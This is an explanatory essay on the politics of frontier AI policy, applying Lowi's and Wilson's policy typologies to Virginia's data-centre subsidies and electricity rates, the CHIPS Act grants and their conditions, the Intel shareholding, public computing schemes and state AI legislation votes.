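# The politics of frontier AI: subsidy, regulation and the linking of issues

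## Kinds of policy and the politics each produces

Governments support advanced artificial intelligence through research grants, tax breaks, chip subsidies and public computing centres. They also restrict it through safety duties on developers, export licences for chips and limits on data centres. The politics of frontier AI is the contest over both kinds of decision and over how one leads to the other. Different people take part depending on the kind of decision, and political scientists have argued about why since the 1960s.

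Virginia has experienced both kinds of politics. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models. For more than fifteen years the state has let operators buy their equipment free of sales tax if they invest and hire enough there. Other states wanted the same buildings and offered similar terms. Each operator signs its own agreement with the state, and nobody in particular loses when one more signs. Then demand for electricity climbed, and the argument turned to who should pay for new power lines and power stations, since somebody else would have to pay whatever the data centres did not. In November 2025 the commission that sets Virginia's electricity rates created a separate class for the largest customers of Dominion Energy, the main utility, and required them to pay for a minimum share of the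 capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not.

It is not obvious when or why a subsidy turns into regulation, as one seems to have begun to do in Virginia. It is also not obvious when legislators can successfully trade support on one issue for help on another. A legislator who worries about electricity bills may trade a vote on tax breaks for help with those bills, or refuse to support an AI safety rule until the deal covers power prices. A third question is why safety rules for the most capable models sometimes remain the business of a few specialists, when an electricity bill gets the attention of every household that receives one.

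### Some terms of AI law and American lawmaking

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers need a way to identify these models, preferably before anyone has tested them, and several have chosen to use compute. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model and, by extension, the chips and data centres that supply it. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. California's frontier AI act of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, where an operation is roughly a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. These thresholds are only a proxy for capability, because better training methods can make a model more capable at the same compute.

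In the United States, Congress and the states both make law, and a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can write a federal rule as a floor, which bars only weaker state rules, or as a ceiling, which bars stricter ones as well. A company that already faces safety duties in California may gain a lot from a ceiling but nothing from a floor, so it is hard to tell what somebody wants just from knowing that they favour preemption.

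Most bills in Congress fail. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, an undated teaching chapter on interest groups, lists the points where a bill can be stopped: several committees, floor votes in two chambers, the filibuster (in the Senate a minority can block most bills unless sixty of the hundred senators vote to end debate), the president's veto and the courts. Legislators with a measure that could not get past all of these on its own therefore try to attach it to a must-pass bill, one that their colleagues feel bound to enact. The usual example is the annual defence authorization, which can include a rule about AI chips alongside military pay.

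### Lowi's argument

Most later work starts from a theory that Theodore Lowi, an American political scientist, set out in a 1964 book review, *American Business, Public Policy, Case-Studies, and Political Theory*. Lowi argued that the type of policy at stake shapes the political relationship, so each type should have its own politics. He reasoned that people's relations with one another depend on what they expect to get out of them, and that in politics those expectations depend on what government hands out or imposes. This reversed the usual view at the time, which treated policy as the result of groups pressing on government.

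The argument depends mostly on its middle step. Lowi specified in a footnote that he meant expectations about what the outcomes could be, not the outcomes themselves. For example, people can organize for and against a tax that never passes.

He distinguished three types of policy. Distributive policy hands out benefits in small pieces, each decided more or less separately, so those who gain and those who pay don't have to confront each other. The classic American case is federal money for rivers and harbours, where members of Congress, the army's engineers and local beneficiaries formed a close and stable group. Regulatory policy applies a general rule, which requires a direct choice about who gains and who loses. Redistributive policy, such as an income tax or a pension system, moves resources between groups almost as broad as social classes.

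Lowi used the term "arena" for the participants and habits of conflict that develop around each kind of policy. In the distributive arena, committees keep control and members support one another's projects, usually by trading votes (logrolling). In the regulatory arena, coalitions form around a particular rule and later break up. In the redistributive arena, the large national associations of business and labour oppose each other, and the sides stay much the same for years.

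Lowi imagined a week in the life of a big business association. On Monday its members agree about the income tax and the welfare state. On Tuesday they split into their separate trades over regulation. By Wednesday, when they turn to subsidies, the association has hardly any identity left. An association of technology companies might divide in the same way. The same members could unite against a special tax on AI profits, quarrel over export licences that hurt chip designers more than software firms, and then compete for tax breaks at rival sites.

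*Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice* (Lowi 1972) includes a fourth type, constituent policy, which sets up or rearranges the machinery of government, as when a state creates an AI office. In 1964 Lowi had also named foreign policy as an obvious further category but set it aside, partly because the United States is only one participant among several. He did not design his scheme for cases such as a bargain between Washington and Beijing over chips.

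### The tariff, 1930 and 1962

His best evidence came from the American tariff, where the politics changed though the subject stayed the same. E. E. Schattschneider had described the older politics in *Politics, Pressures and the Tariff* (1935), a study of how Congress wrote the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. Congress set duties item by item, so a manufacturer could ask for a duty on its own product without affecting anyone else's, and a committee could grant nearly every request. Consumers paid a little more for each of many goods. Schattschneider thought a policy so "hospitable and catholic" in effect "disorganizes the opposition", since an industry with reason to fight another's duty could ask for one of its own instead.

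The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 gave President Kennedy general authority to cut duties in negotiations with other countries. A firm could no longer seek a favourable duty on its own product and ignore the rest of the schedule, because the fight was now over the general rule. The free-trade side, which had consistently lost until then, won even though the number of industries that wanted protection had not fallen much and almost the whole South had abandoned free trade. Lowi argues that it won because the tariff "had finally lost its traditional definition".

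Lowi used the roll calls to argue against the more mundane explanation that Kennedy won the votes by making concessions to the textile industry. On a House motion to send the bill back to committee, 37 of the 44 Democrats who voted for protection were Southerners, mainly from textile and oil states. In the Senate, the Southerners split 10 to 10 on the "peril point", a safeguard for domestic industries that tariff cuts might injure. Lowi reckoned the concessions had probably won Kennedy only Georgia's votes. Decision-making had also moved to the floor of Congress, because the committees could not settle disputes that the interested groups had failed to settle among themselves.

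Lowi called the tariff the best test of his scheme that he had yet found. It is a good test, but it is a single case, and he already knew the outcome. A depression and a world war also came between the two acts. In 1934, Congress began to hand tariff bargaining to the president instead of setting rates line by line, as it had in 1930. That was a political decision about the policy's form. The tariff is therefore better evidence that a policy's form shapes the conflict around it than that the influence runs only one way.

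### Wilson's grid

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, kept Lowi's basic idea but rejected his categories. In *Political Organizations* (1973), Wilson objected that the categories were hard to tell apart except in extreme cases, and that Lowi's predictions often failed. Lowi expected regulation to produce a contest between organized groups. But in the 1960s Congress passed car-safety laws over the objections of well-organized manufacturers, although motorists had no comparable organization. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) compares Lowi's and Wilson's approaches.

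Wilson classified policies by whether few or many people pay for them and whether few or many gain. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), gives Wilson's names for the four combinations. The AI measures in the last column are illustrations, and some fit better than others.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | An AI measure that roughly fits |
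|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | A sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety duties on developers of frontier models |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | A rule on whether developers must pay for the copyrighted works they train on |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | A tax-funded public body that tests AI models |

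These patterns follow from who has an incentive to organize. A data-centre operator that stands to save millions will hire a lobbyist, but taxpayers will not read a bill that costs them a few dollars each. The beneficiaries in client politics therefore prefer to keep things quiet. When the costs are concentrated on an industry and the benefits are spread across the public, the industry organizes and the public does not, so nothing happens unless somebody takes up the public's cause. Wilson thought legislators had much to gain from doing so. Those who do tend to pick a villain, preferably a corporation, and have little reason to compromise, because compromise would weaken the moral appeal that holds their support together.

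When a policy benefits one small group at the expense of another, as with publishers and AI developers over copyright, both sides organize and neither wins permanently. They settle on something like a charter of rights and duties, keep trying to renegotiate it, and often go to court. A public testing body gives hardly anyone a strong private reason to fight over it. Any debate will probably be about the proper size of government.

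Lowi's and Wilson's theories lead to different, testable predictions about the politics of Virginia's electricity rates. Lowi would class the rates as regulation and expect organized groups on both sides. Wilson would focus on how the cost falls on a few large customers while the benefit is spread over millions of bills. He would expect an organized industry on one side and an official or campaigner who has taken up the households' case on the other.

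Wilson also distinguished adopting a new policy from amending an old one. A new policy usually requires a shift in opinion about what government may properly do. Organized groups can rarely cause that shift alone; it takes a crisis, unusual leadership or ideas that have built up through the press. Once government has the new power, people soon take it for granted, and later fights are over how to divide the costs and benefits. The first law to put safety duties on AI developers may therefore have different politics from the fifth amendment to that law, even if the costs fall on the same companies.

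### Trouble with the categories

The heaviest criticism of Lowi's typology came from researchers who tried to apply it. Greenberg, Miller and colleagues (1977), in *Developing Public Policy Theory*, wanted to test a set of hypotheses, including Lowi's, on dozens of published case studies. Lowi had made specific predictions, for instance that legislators would offer few floor amendments to distributive bills because committees would already have settled matters. But the team got stuck before it could test them, when it tried to decide which type each policy belonged to.

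Their main example is the Chicago Transit Authority, which asked the state of Illinois for a subsidy. The request failed, largely because of a fight over whose money would pay for it, although a subsidy of that kind looks distributive and might have passed quietly. Almost any subsidy could fail the same way, since the money has to come from somewhere. American chip policy is similarly mixed. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gives grants to particular factories and also limits what the recipients may build in China. Ferejohn (1985), in *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'*, found the same problem in government agencies. He liked the theory but could never decide where to draw the lines between types of policy, and the agencies that interested him most always seemed to run several types at once. The US Department of Commerce does this too, since it awards chip grants and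 also licenses chip exports.

Policies are even harder to classify because proposals change over time. A theory that predicts the politics from the type of policy needs to know the type at the start, but sometimes it becomes clear only once the fight is over. Greenberg and colleagues point out that a prediction made with information from the end of the process is really an explanation after the fact. The Chicago subsidy, for example, looks like redistribution or regulation mainly to someone who knows how it failed.

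People may also see the same policy as different types. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, began as a proposal to tax workers for the benefit of old people, which sounds redistributive. The American Medical Association tried to recast it as government control of doctors, and persuaded some people but not others. Greenberg and colleagues answer on Lowi's behalf that long experience with similar issues gives everyone much the same expectations, and that these settle the type. This answer works where nearly everyone agrees, but it works worst for new policies, as Wilson had noticed, because people have little experience to go on. Frontier AI is among the newest policy subjects, and one legislator may see a safety rule as consumer protection while another sees it as a handicap in a race with China.

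Wilson's grid has a version of each problem, though it looks tidier. DeLong repeats a question from another reviewer, Peter Schuck, about what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This is usually true of rules against rare disasters. The developer can estimate its compliance costs, but no one can say with much confidence which accident the rule prevented.

Gustavsson asks what the costs and benefits should be measured against. His example is a proposal to lower a Swedish marginal tax rate from 65 to 60 per cent. Compared with having no income tax, even the lower rate takes from the few for the many, but compared with the existing rate, the cut benefits the few at everybody else's expense, which is how the people debating it saw it. Repealing Virginia's exemption could likewise be described as ending a subsidy to one industry or as imposing a new tax on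 it, and the companies affected will certainly call it a new tax.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* goes further and drops costs and benefits as the starting point, arguing that politics itself determines how they are distributed. It instead sorts issues by whether supporters and opponents have organized.

### Reframing as a move in the game

Types can still be useful when people disagree about which one a policy belongs to. The American Medical Association wanted the fight over Medicare to be about doctors' freedom because it expected to do better in that fight than in one about pensioners' hospital bills. Lowi remarked in his footnote on expectations that an important strategy in any controversy is to define the issue in redistributive terms, so as to broaden the support or the opposition. If he is right, such disagreement is often part of the political struggle, and a researcher can study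 who is trying to change the policy's type and where.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* uses the term "judo politics" for deliberately changing the configuration of interests you face into one you would prefer. The chapter's best example relies more on programme design than on rhetoric. Franklin Roosevelt insisted on funding Social Security, the American public pension, through a tax on wages, so that workers would see the deduction, feel they had a right to the pension and support the programme in future. He later explained that this would prevent any politician from scrapping it.

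This defence weakens the theory. If participants can change a policy's type, the type cannot be a fixed cause of the politics, and Greenberg and colleagues are still right that a half-successful reframing leaves the observer with no rule for classifying the policy. A weaker but probably truer claim is that a policy's form makes some coalitions easy to build and others hard, and that people fight over the form because they know this. Changing only how a policy is described may have little effect. A campaigner can describe a data-centre tax break as a charge on every family in the state, but few people will organize against it until the charge appears somewhere a family can see it, such as a monthly bill.

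### Four signs of a change of arena

A policy has probably moved from the distributive to the regulatory arena when organized losers appear, votes begin to divide, the decision moves to another committee or agency, and officials can no longer split the benefit into separate pieces. Outsiders can check these signs, which helps when people disagree about how to label a policy. The tariff showed all four at some point between 1930 and 1962.

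Signs that a policy's losers have organized include a trade association testifying against a bill, a consumer advocate joining a rate case, or a new campaign group with a budget. Complaints from scattered individuals do not count, because widely spread costs always produce some. For votes, the relevant evidence is a change over time in the same legislature, either in the margin of passage or in the number of floor amendments. American parties now oppose each other on so many issues that a party-line vote on a tax break may not be evidence of disagreement about tax breaks. A split within a party, like that of the Southern senators in 1962, is better evidence.

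A change of venue is the easiest of the four to put a date on. In Virginia, the legislature passed the tax exemption and a development agency handles the company agreements, but the electricity dispute went to a utility commission, which must hear the parties and divide a cost among classes of customer. Venues can also change for routine reasons, such as a reorganization of committees, so it matters whether the change brought in new participants.

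It takes more judgement to decide whether a policy is separable, meaning that officials can approve one applicant without changing what the next one gets or pays. A sales-tax exemption is nearly separable, at least until the lost revenue strains the budget. Access to the power grid is not separable where capacity is limited, because reserving capacity for one data centre means another customer must wait for it or pay to replace it.

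This last sign, that the benefit is no longer separable, describes the policy itself, whereas losers, votes and venues describe the politics around it. Inferring a policy's type from its politics and then using the type to explain those politics is circular. On Lowi's theory, the benefit should stop being separable first, and organized conflict should follow. If the conflict arrives while officials can still hand out the benefit piece by piece, as with the Chicago transit subsidy, then something else is causing it, perhaps the way the subsidy is paid for or an advocate who has found a good issue. In Virginia, electricity had become a regulatory question by the end of 2025, but the commission's ruling did not change the sales-tax exemption, and each new operator could still sign for its tax break individually.

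## Public money for chips, research and computing power, and its conditions

Much of what American governments spend on AI is distributive in Lowi's sense, since officials can split it into separate awards across many districts. The coalitions behind such spending are often much larger than a bare majority. This seems odd, because each extra supporter wants a project that the other members must help pay for.

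Barry Weingast, an American political scientist, gave the standard explanation in 1979 for why legislatures give every district a project. Suppose a legislature has 101 members, and each district could have a project worth 12 to it that costs 10, with the cost spread evenly over all districts. If only a bare majority of 51 districts get projects, a member who doesn't know whether hers will be included has a 51 in 101 chance of getting one, but pays her share of all 51 either way. Her expected gain is (51/101) × (12 − 10), or about 1. If every district gets a project, she gains 12 − 10 = 2 for certain. The argument assumes that projects are worth more than they cost and that members can't tell in advance who will be left out. Disciplined parties weaken the second assumption, because a majority party knows whom to exclude.

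Who picks the projects also matters. Rundquist and Ferejohn (1975), in *Observations on a Distributive Theory of Policy Making*, examined distributive theory against two American spending programmes. The approach they drew on assumes that organizing decision-making differently would expose it to different influences and change the resulting policy. Congress chose the projects in the old rivers and harbours bills, but for chip factories it set the total funding and the criteria, and the Department of Commerce chose the factories.

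### The coalition behind the CHIPS Act

Chip factories are part of frontier AI policy because the most advanced AI chips come mainly from Asia, above all from TSMC in Taiwan. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion to change that. According to the CHIPS Program Office (2023), which runs the grants within the Commerce Department, $39 billion was for factories and equipment, $13.2 billion for research and workforce training, and $500 million for international supply chains. The act also created a 25 per cent tax credit on the cost of building and equipping a chip factory, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025. The $280 billion total reported in the press includes wider science programmes, most of whose funding later Congresses would have to approve.

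Congress created the grant programme in the defence authorization it passed in 2020, but did not fund it. Thomas (2022), in *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*, describes how the funding later passed. In 2021 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, attached it to a larger bill on science and competition with China, hoping that the popular chip money would help the rest pass. The House version included so many unrelated provisions that only one Republican voted for it. In June 2022 the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, threatened to block the legislation unless Democrats dropped a separate bill on taxes, health care and climate. Democrats appeared to drop most of that bill, and the Senate passed the chip bill by 64 votes to 33. Seventeen Republicans voted in favour, according to EY's *Senate passes $280 billion 'Chips-Plus'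 bill, 64-33, aimed at keeping US competitive* (2022).

The Senate vote seems largely to fit Weingast's argument, but the House vote, 243 to 187 with 24 Republicans in favour, fits it less well. Within hours of the Senate vote, Democrats announced that they had a deal on the climate bill after all, and House Republican leaders told their members to vote against the chip bill. Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House science committee, had helped to shape the chip bill but voted against it.

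Local benefits explain why some Republicans broke ranks to support the bill. At least five of those named in The Hill's *House passes chips and science bill, sending measure to Biden’s desk* came from Ohio, where Intel planned a large factory. But Texas also stood to gain billions, and The Texas Tribune found only two Texas Republicans in favour. The prospect of a factory evidently helps to build a coalition, but it did not keep this one out of a party fight over another bill.

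The bill had critics on the right and the left, but neither group spoke for an industry that expected to lose from it. Murray, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *24 House Republicans break with leadership, vote with Democrats*, report Republican complaints of "corporate welfare". Bernie Sanders objected to giving money to profitable companies.

Commerce concentrated the money on a few firms. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) lists up to $11.6 billion in grants and loans for TSMC, $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.2 billion for Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung. Those four account for more than four-fifths of what Commerce had awarded to 19 companies by January 2025. The smallest award, to Edwards Vacuum, was $18 million. But the programme's application rules also widen its support. Mondaq's *CHIPS Act Funding Opportunities*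 notes that an applicant must already have been offered a state or local incentive, so every project has state or local officials committed to it when it applies.

The list had grown to 49 projects at 24 companies by mid-July 2026, with about $31.7 billion in direct funding, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion by April. USA Rare Earth, one of the newer recipients, will use the money for a mine and processing plant in Texas and magnet factories in Oklahoma and South Carolina. The act's last annual appropriation was for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, and the tax credit is open only to factories that start construction before the end of 2026.

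### Public computing power

Universities can't afford the compute that frontier developers use, and governments have begun to supply some. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal scheme to give researchers access to computing power, data and models. In January 2023, a task force ordered by Congress proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation instead started a pilot a year later, with computing time from other agencies and about two dozen companies. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operating centre for up to $35 million. That sum covers coordination but not computers, so the scheme still relies on agencies and companies to contribute them.

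President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research, and to aim for a first demonstration within 270 days, by August 2026. An executive order can't appropriate money. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investments in the mission and agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

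CalCompute is California's plan for a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California. The legislature included it in the state's frontier AI safety act of 2025. The act creates a consortium to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but that part takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, had long campaigned for public computing power. CalCompute cost the state nothing at the time, and it gave academics and start-ups something to gain from a bill that otherwise imposed duties on large developers.

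The three schemes together have received far less money than the chip factories. One reason, based on Wilson's grid, may be that a chipmaker hoping for billions will spend years lobbying, while each researcher who might win some computing time has little incentive to. There was also a national security argument for the chip grants, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from lobbying.

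### Conditions on chip grants

The government can control what a company does by attaching conditions to a grant. The company accepts the conditions in a contract, which officials can enforce without a law that binds the whole industry.

Congress wrote the strictest condition into the CHIPS Act. For ten years after an award, a recipient may not materially expand advanced chip production in a "foreign country of concern", chiefly China. The Commerce Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America* defines a material expansion as one that adds more than 5 per cent to a plant's capacity. For plants that make older kinds of chip, the limit is 10 per cent on new production lines. Recipients also may not do certain joint research with listed foreign entities or license sensitive technology to them. The department's rule requires every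 recipient to sign a binding agreement, and Commerce can take back the entire award from one that breaks it.

These terms most constrain companies such as Samsung and SK hynix, which already have large factories in China. A chipmaker that takes no grant is not bound by them, but the tax credit carries a similar ten-year limit, and American export licences restrict the equipment the company could install.

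Commerce added further conditions of its own. The statute required applicants to make commitments to workers and communities but gave little detail. In its funding notice of February 2023, Commerce asked large applicants for a childcare plan that covered construction workers as well as factory staff, which the White House (2023) called "a novel requirement". It also required companies with more than $150 million in direct funding to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *Chipmakers receiving CHIPS Act funding ordered to share profits with US government*, Commerce said this would matter only where a project significantly beat its forecasts. The government's share could not exceed 75 per cent of the grant, according to Deseret News.

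Commerce has easily removed some of the conditions it had added. Since January 2025 it has renegotiated awards with 14 companies. GAO reports that changes to nine companies' workforce plans included removing childcare requirements, and that Commerce dropped profit-sharing for two projects and revised it for a third. Commerce had agreed profit-sharing for 27 of 40 projects, so most of those agreements apparently survive. GAO mentions no change to the limits on China, which Commerce could not waive without Congress.

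Commerce also had less leverage than the size of the grants suggests. After TSMC and Micron raised their planned investment, their grants came to under 4 per cent of it, while Samsung's came to 12.8 per cent of its own. The tax credit covers 35 per cent of qualifying costs, and a company can claim it without providing childcare. A firm that found the grant conditions too burdensome could give up the grant and still claim the tax credit, which was the larger subsidy.

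Negotiating conditions takes time. Commerce announced its first final award more than two years after the act passed. TSMC cited uncertainty over its grant as one reason for delaying its second Arizona factory, and one applicant complained that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". Some of the delay came from checking whether the projects were financially sound. A government that wants factories quickly will find it hard to threaten to withhold the money.

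### The Intel shareholding

In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act. His administration then began renegotiating the awards, and in August it converted Intel's grants into shares. Bloomberg Government's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) reports that the government received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that it had promised but not yet paid. Of this, $5.7 billion came from the factory award and $3.2 billion from a defence programme called Secure Enclave.

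The deal removed conditions as well as adding one. Intel's original award depended on construction milestones at six projects. Under the amended award, a project counts as complete once Intel has spent the amount of the award on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, and Commerce declared all six projects complete on the day it signed. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones. Commerce also gave up its power to withhold money from Intel's unfinished Ohio factory at a time when it might have needed that power. In February 2025 Intel had delayed the factory's opening from 2026 to 2030, and that July it said it might cancel the factory if it couldn't find enough customers.

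In exchange, the government gained shares in Intel and a warrant to buy more. The warrant, which Intel (2025) registered in a September 2025 filing, covers up to 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its chip manufacturing business. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to discourage the company from selling its majority stake in that business. The shares give the government little formal control, because it agreed to take no board seat and, with limited exceptions, to vote with Intel's directors. A president whose government owns a tenth of a company may have informal influence over it, but that influence is hard to measure and hard for a court to enforce.

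The deal binds only Intel. CTech reports that the company warned investors the shareholding might hurt its sales abroad and lead other governments to convert their grants into shares too, or to withhold new ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, Intel also warned that courts, Congress or a later administration might undo the arrangement.

Commerce has nonetheless often taken shares in companies in return for new funding. USA Rare Earth gave it equity worth $277 million for a grant of the same size. In July 2026, CNA's *US signs letters of intent worth $874 million to boost semiconductor research* reported planned awards to seven companies, with the government taking a minority stake in each. One of them, GlobalFoundries, had said in August 2025 that the government held no stake in it. Reuters' *US to award US$389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors* describes four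 more awards on similar terms, with non-voting shares. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA va deveni acționar în patru companii private*, a Romanian report, cites a Council on Foreign Relations count of 43 federal shareholding deals, not all of them in chips, worth $29.9 billion between the start of 2025 and July 2026.

These deals have conditions attached, but they look more distributive than regulatory. The Commerce Department negotiates with one company at a time, and the terms it sets for USA Rare Earth don't apply to Micron. Without a general rule, the industry as a whole has nothing to organize against. The CHIPS Act's limit on expanding chip manufacturing in China comes closer to regulation, because it applies to every recipient.

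Conditional funding also gives power to whoever controls the funds at the time. A safety condition in a grant agreement could disappear quickly if the agreement were cancelled. In August 2025 Commerce cancelled a $7.4 billion agreement with Natcast, the non-profit that the previous administration had chosen to run a national chip research centre, arguing that Natcast had been created illegally. Natcast laid off its whole staff the next month. By GAO's count, Commerce has cancelled $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress gave it for chip research, and it has no detailed plan for meeting all the duties that came with the money.

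### Research grants as regulation

The best-known safety regime built on research grants comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried that they might create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 they agreed to pause certain experiments, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines. These banned some experiments and sorted the rest by risk, requiring stricter laboratory containment for the riskier ones.

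NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, but it could withdraw their funding. From 1978 its guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH support for such work, including experiments funded by others. One careless laboratory could therefore put its whole university's grants at risk, which gave the university a reason to police its staff. NIH withdrew grants from Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried an unapproved form of gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980.

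The NIH guidelines did not bind companies without NIH money, although many said they followed them and NIH set up a voluntary scheme for such companies. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have bound everyone, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that made the guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA work in the city, including privately funded work.

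The NIH system worked partly because universities did most of the research and depended on federal grants. Companies may have complied because they feared legislation or lawsuits, or because their scientists had trained in the same universities. These motives are hard to separate now. Fears about recombinant DNA also faded within a few years, and NIH relaxed its rules repeatedly, so nobody found out whether companies would have kept complying voluntarily through a long period of costly restrictions.

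Screening rules for synthetic DNA use grants more indirectly. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen and has a good reason to want it. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. Even a supplier that takes no grants would then have a reason to screen, because it would otherwise lose those customers.

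A rule on buyers influences suppliers in proportion to those buyers' share of the market. A supplier could give up federally funded customers and still sell to everyone else, including buyers with private money. The framework was also easy to suspend. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. In the same order, he asked for a strategy to cover dangerous research done without federal funding, including proposals for legislation where existing powers fell short.

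A funder could copy this design for AI by requiring its grantees to use only models whose developers publish safety test results. This requirement would affect developers that have never applied for a grant. But academic users are a small part of the market for frontier models, so losing them might matter little to a developer with millions of other customers.

### Access to public compute, and developers who don't need it

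A government that owns a supercomputer can decide who uses it and for what. The terms in force so far are mostly those of an ordinary research facility. The NAIRR pilot is for US-based researchers and educators, who submit proposals and accept rules on proper use. Its first call favoured safe and trustworthy AI, but only as a research topic. The Genesis order calls for user vetting, cybersecurity standards and compliance with rules on classified information and exports. California's act gives CalCompute the purpose of advancing safe and ethical AI and leaves the terms of access to the consortium.

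None of these terms requires a user to test a model for dangerous capabilities, or to stop training if the tests find any. Public facilities could add such a requirement, but it would apply to the academics and small companies that need free computing time, who are the least likely to train a frontier model.

Frontier developers can mostly ignore such conditions because they pay for their compute with money from investors and customers, and they need far more of it than NAIRR could offer. None of them received one of the main CHIPS factory awards either. They depend on TSMC, the largest recipient, but the conditions on its grant concern where it builds and with whom it shares technology, and place no safety duty on the companies that train AI models on its chips. In the Genesis Mission, the government also depends in part on the developers, because it wants their models and expertise for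 its own laboratories.

The safety duties in California's act apply to large developers whether or not they use CalCompute, the public computing cluster included in the same act, so the legislature was not trying to use the cluster as leverage. It already had the legal power to impose the duties, and CalCompute gave more people a reason to support the bill. A subsidy can therefore help to pass a safety rule even when the companies bound by the rule don't want the subsidy.

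Direct subsidy would give a government more leverage if frontier developers came to need something that only the government could supply, perhaps federal land, fast permits or loan guarantees. A developer might then accept safety terms in return, but so far its rivals could avoid the terms by refusing the help. A condition that makes a company slower or more expensive than its competitors also gives it a reason to look for private money.

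### How state legislators voted on AI bills

If the type of policy shapes the conflict, legislators should divide differently on bills that protect people from AI than on bills that promote the industry. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. They began with 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and found 32 roll calls, mostly on final passage, with more than 1,700 individual votes.

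Two coders read each bill and classed it as consumer protection if its language was about protecting the public from misuse of AI, preventing illegal discrimination or promoting equal opportunity. They put all other bills, many of which were about economic development, in a second group. For example, a Colorado bill on how state agencies may use facial recognition counted as consumer protection, while a Utah law that set up AI partnerships between universities and companies did not.

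Parinandi and colleagues then estimated, separately for each group of bills, how a yes vote was related to a legislator's party, ideology and committee membership, and to conditions in the state. Some of their models allowed for certain states or bills attracting more yes votes than others. On consumer protection bills, Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes, and conservatives were less likely than liberals to do so even after allowing for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology was consistently related to the vote.

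This result is in the direction Lowi's theory predicts, but the evidence is modest. The predicted chance of a yes vote on a consumer protection bill fell from 99.8 per cent for a Democrat to 84 per cent for a Republican, so most Republicans were still in favour. Bills that come to a final vote usually pass, and these data would miss any more divisive bills that may have died in committee. The published models also don't directly test whether the party gap differs between the two groups. The gap could be nearly the same size in both groups even though it is clear in one and uncertain in the other, especially with only 32 roll calls.

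The coding raises another difficulty because consumer protection bills do not always regulate business. Colorado's facial recognition bill restrained state agencies, so it imposed no concentrated cost on any industry. A bill could also enter the category for its language on discrimination or equality, and Republicans may have been reacting to that language more than to any duty the bill imposed. The second group is also mixed. It includes both measures to attract investment and a commission to study AI's effect on jobs, which hands out no benefits.

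Parinandi and colleagues followed each state year by year to explain which ones adopted AI laws. States were less likely to introduce or adopt AI bills when unemployment or inflation was higher. Unified Democratic control made adoption somewhat more likely, although the evidence for this was weaker, and the legislature's average ideology made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that in hard times lawmakers don't want voters to think they are promoting a technology that destroys jobs.

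That explanation is plausible, but the data can't establish it. The study uses national inflation figures, so every state has the same value in a given year, and there are only about half a dozen values in all. Unemployment was highest in 2020, when the pandemic also disrupted legislative sessions. Part of the apparent economic effect could therefore come from unusual years. In some models, legislators were also more likely to vote yes when unemployment and inflation were higher, which complicates the explanation. The researchers tentatively suggest that legislators see the value of AI bills in bad times but put off adopting them until conditions improve.

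AI votes were less partisan than the average vote at the start of the period but had become more partisan than average by 2022. The study can't show whether legislators changed their minds or more divisive kinds of bill reached the floor. It also ends just as ChatGPT appeared, before states considered safety duties for frontier models. In an interview with Grossmann (2025) for *Making AI policy*, Parinandi called the study "already dated". He said that both parties had since competed for AI investment and that many Democrats had grown reluctant to regulate. He thought consumer groups had pushed for the protective laws and large technology companies for the development laws. That would fit Wilson's account, but it is an expert's impression, and his study did not measure lobbying.

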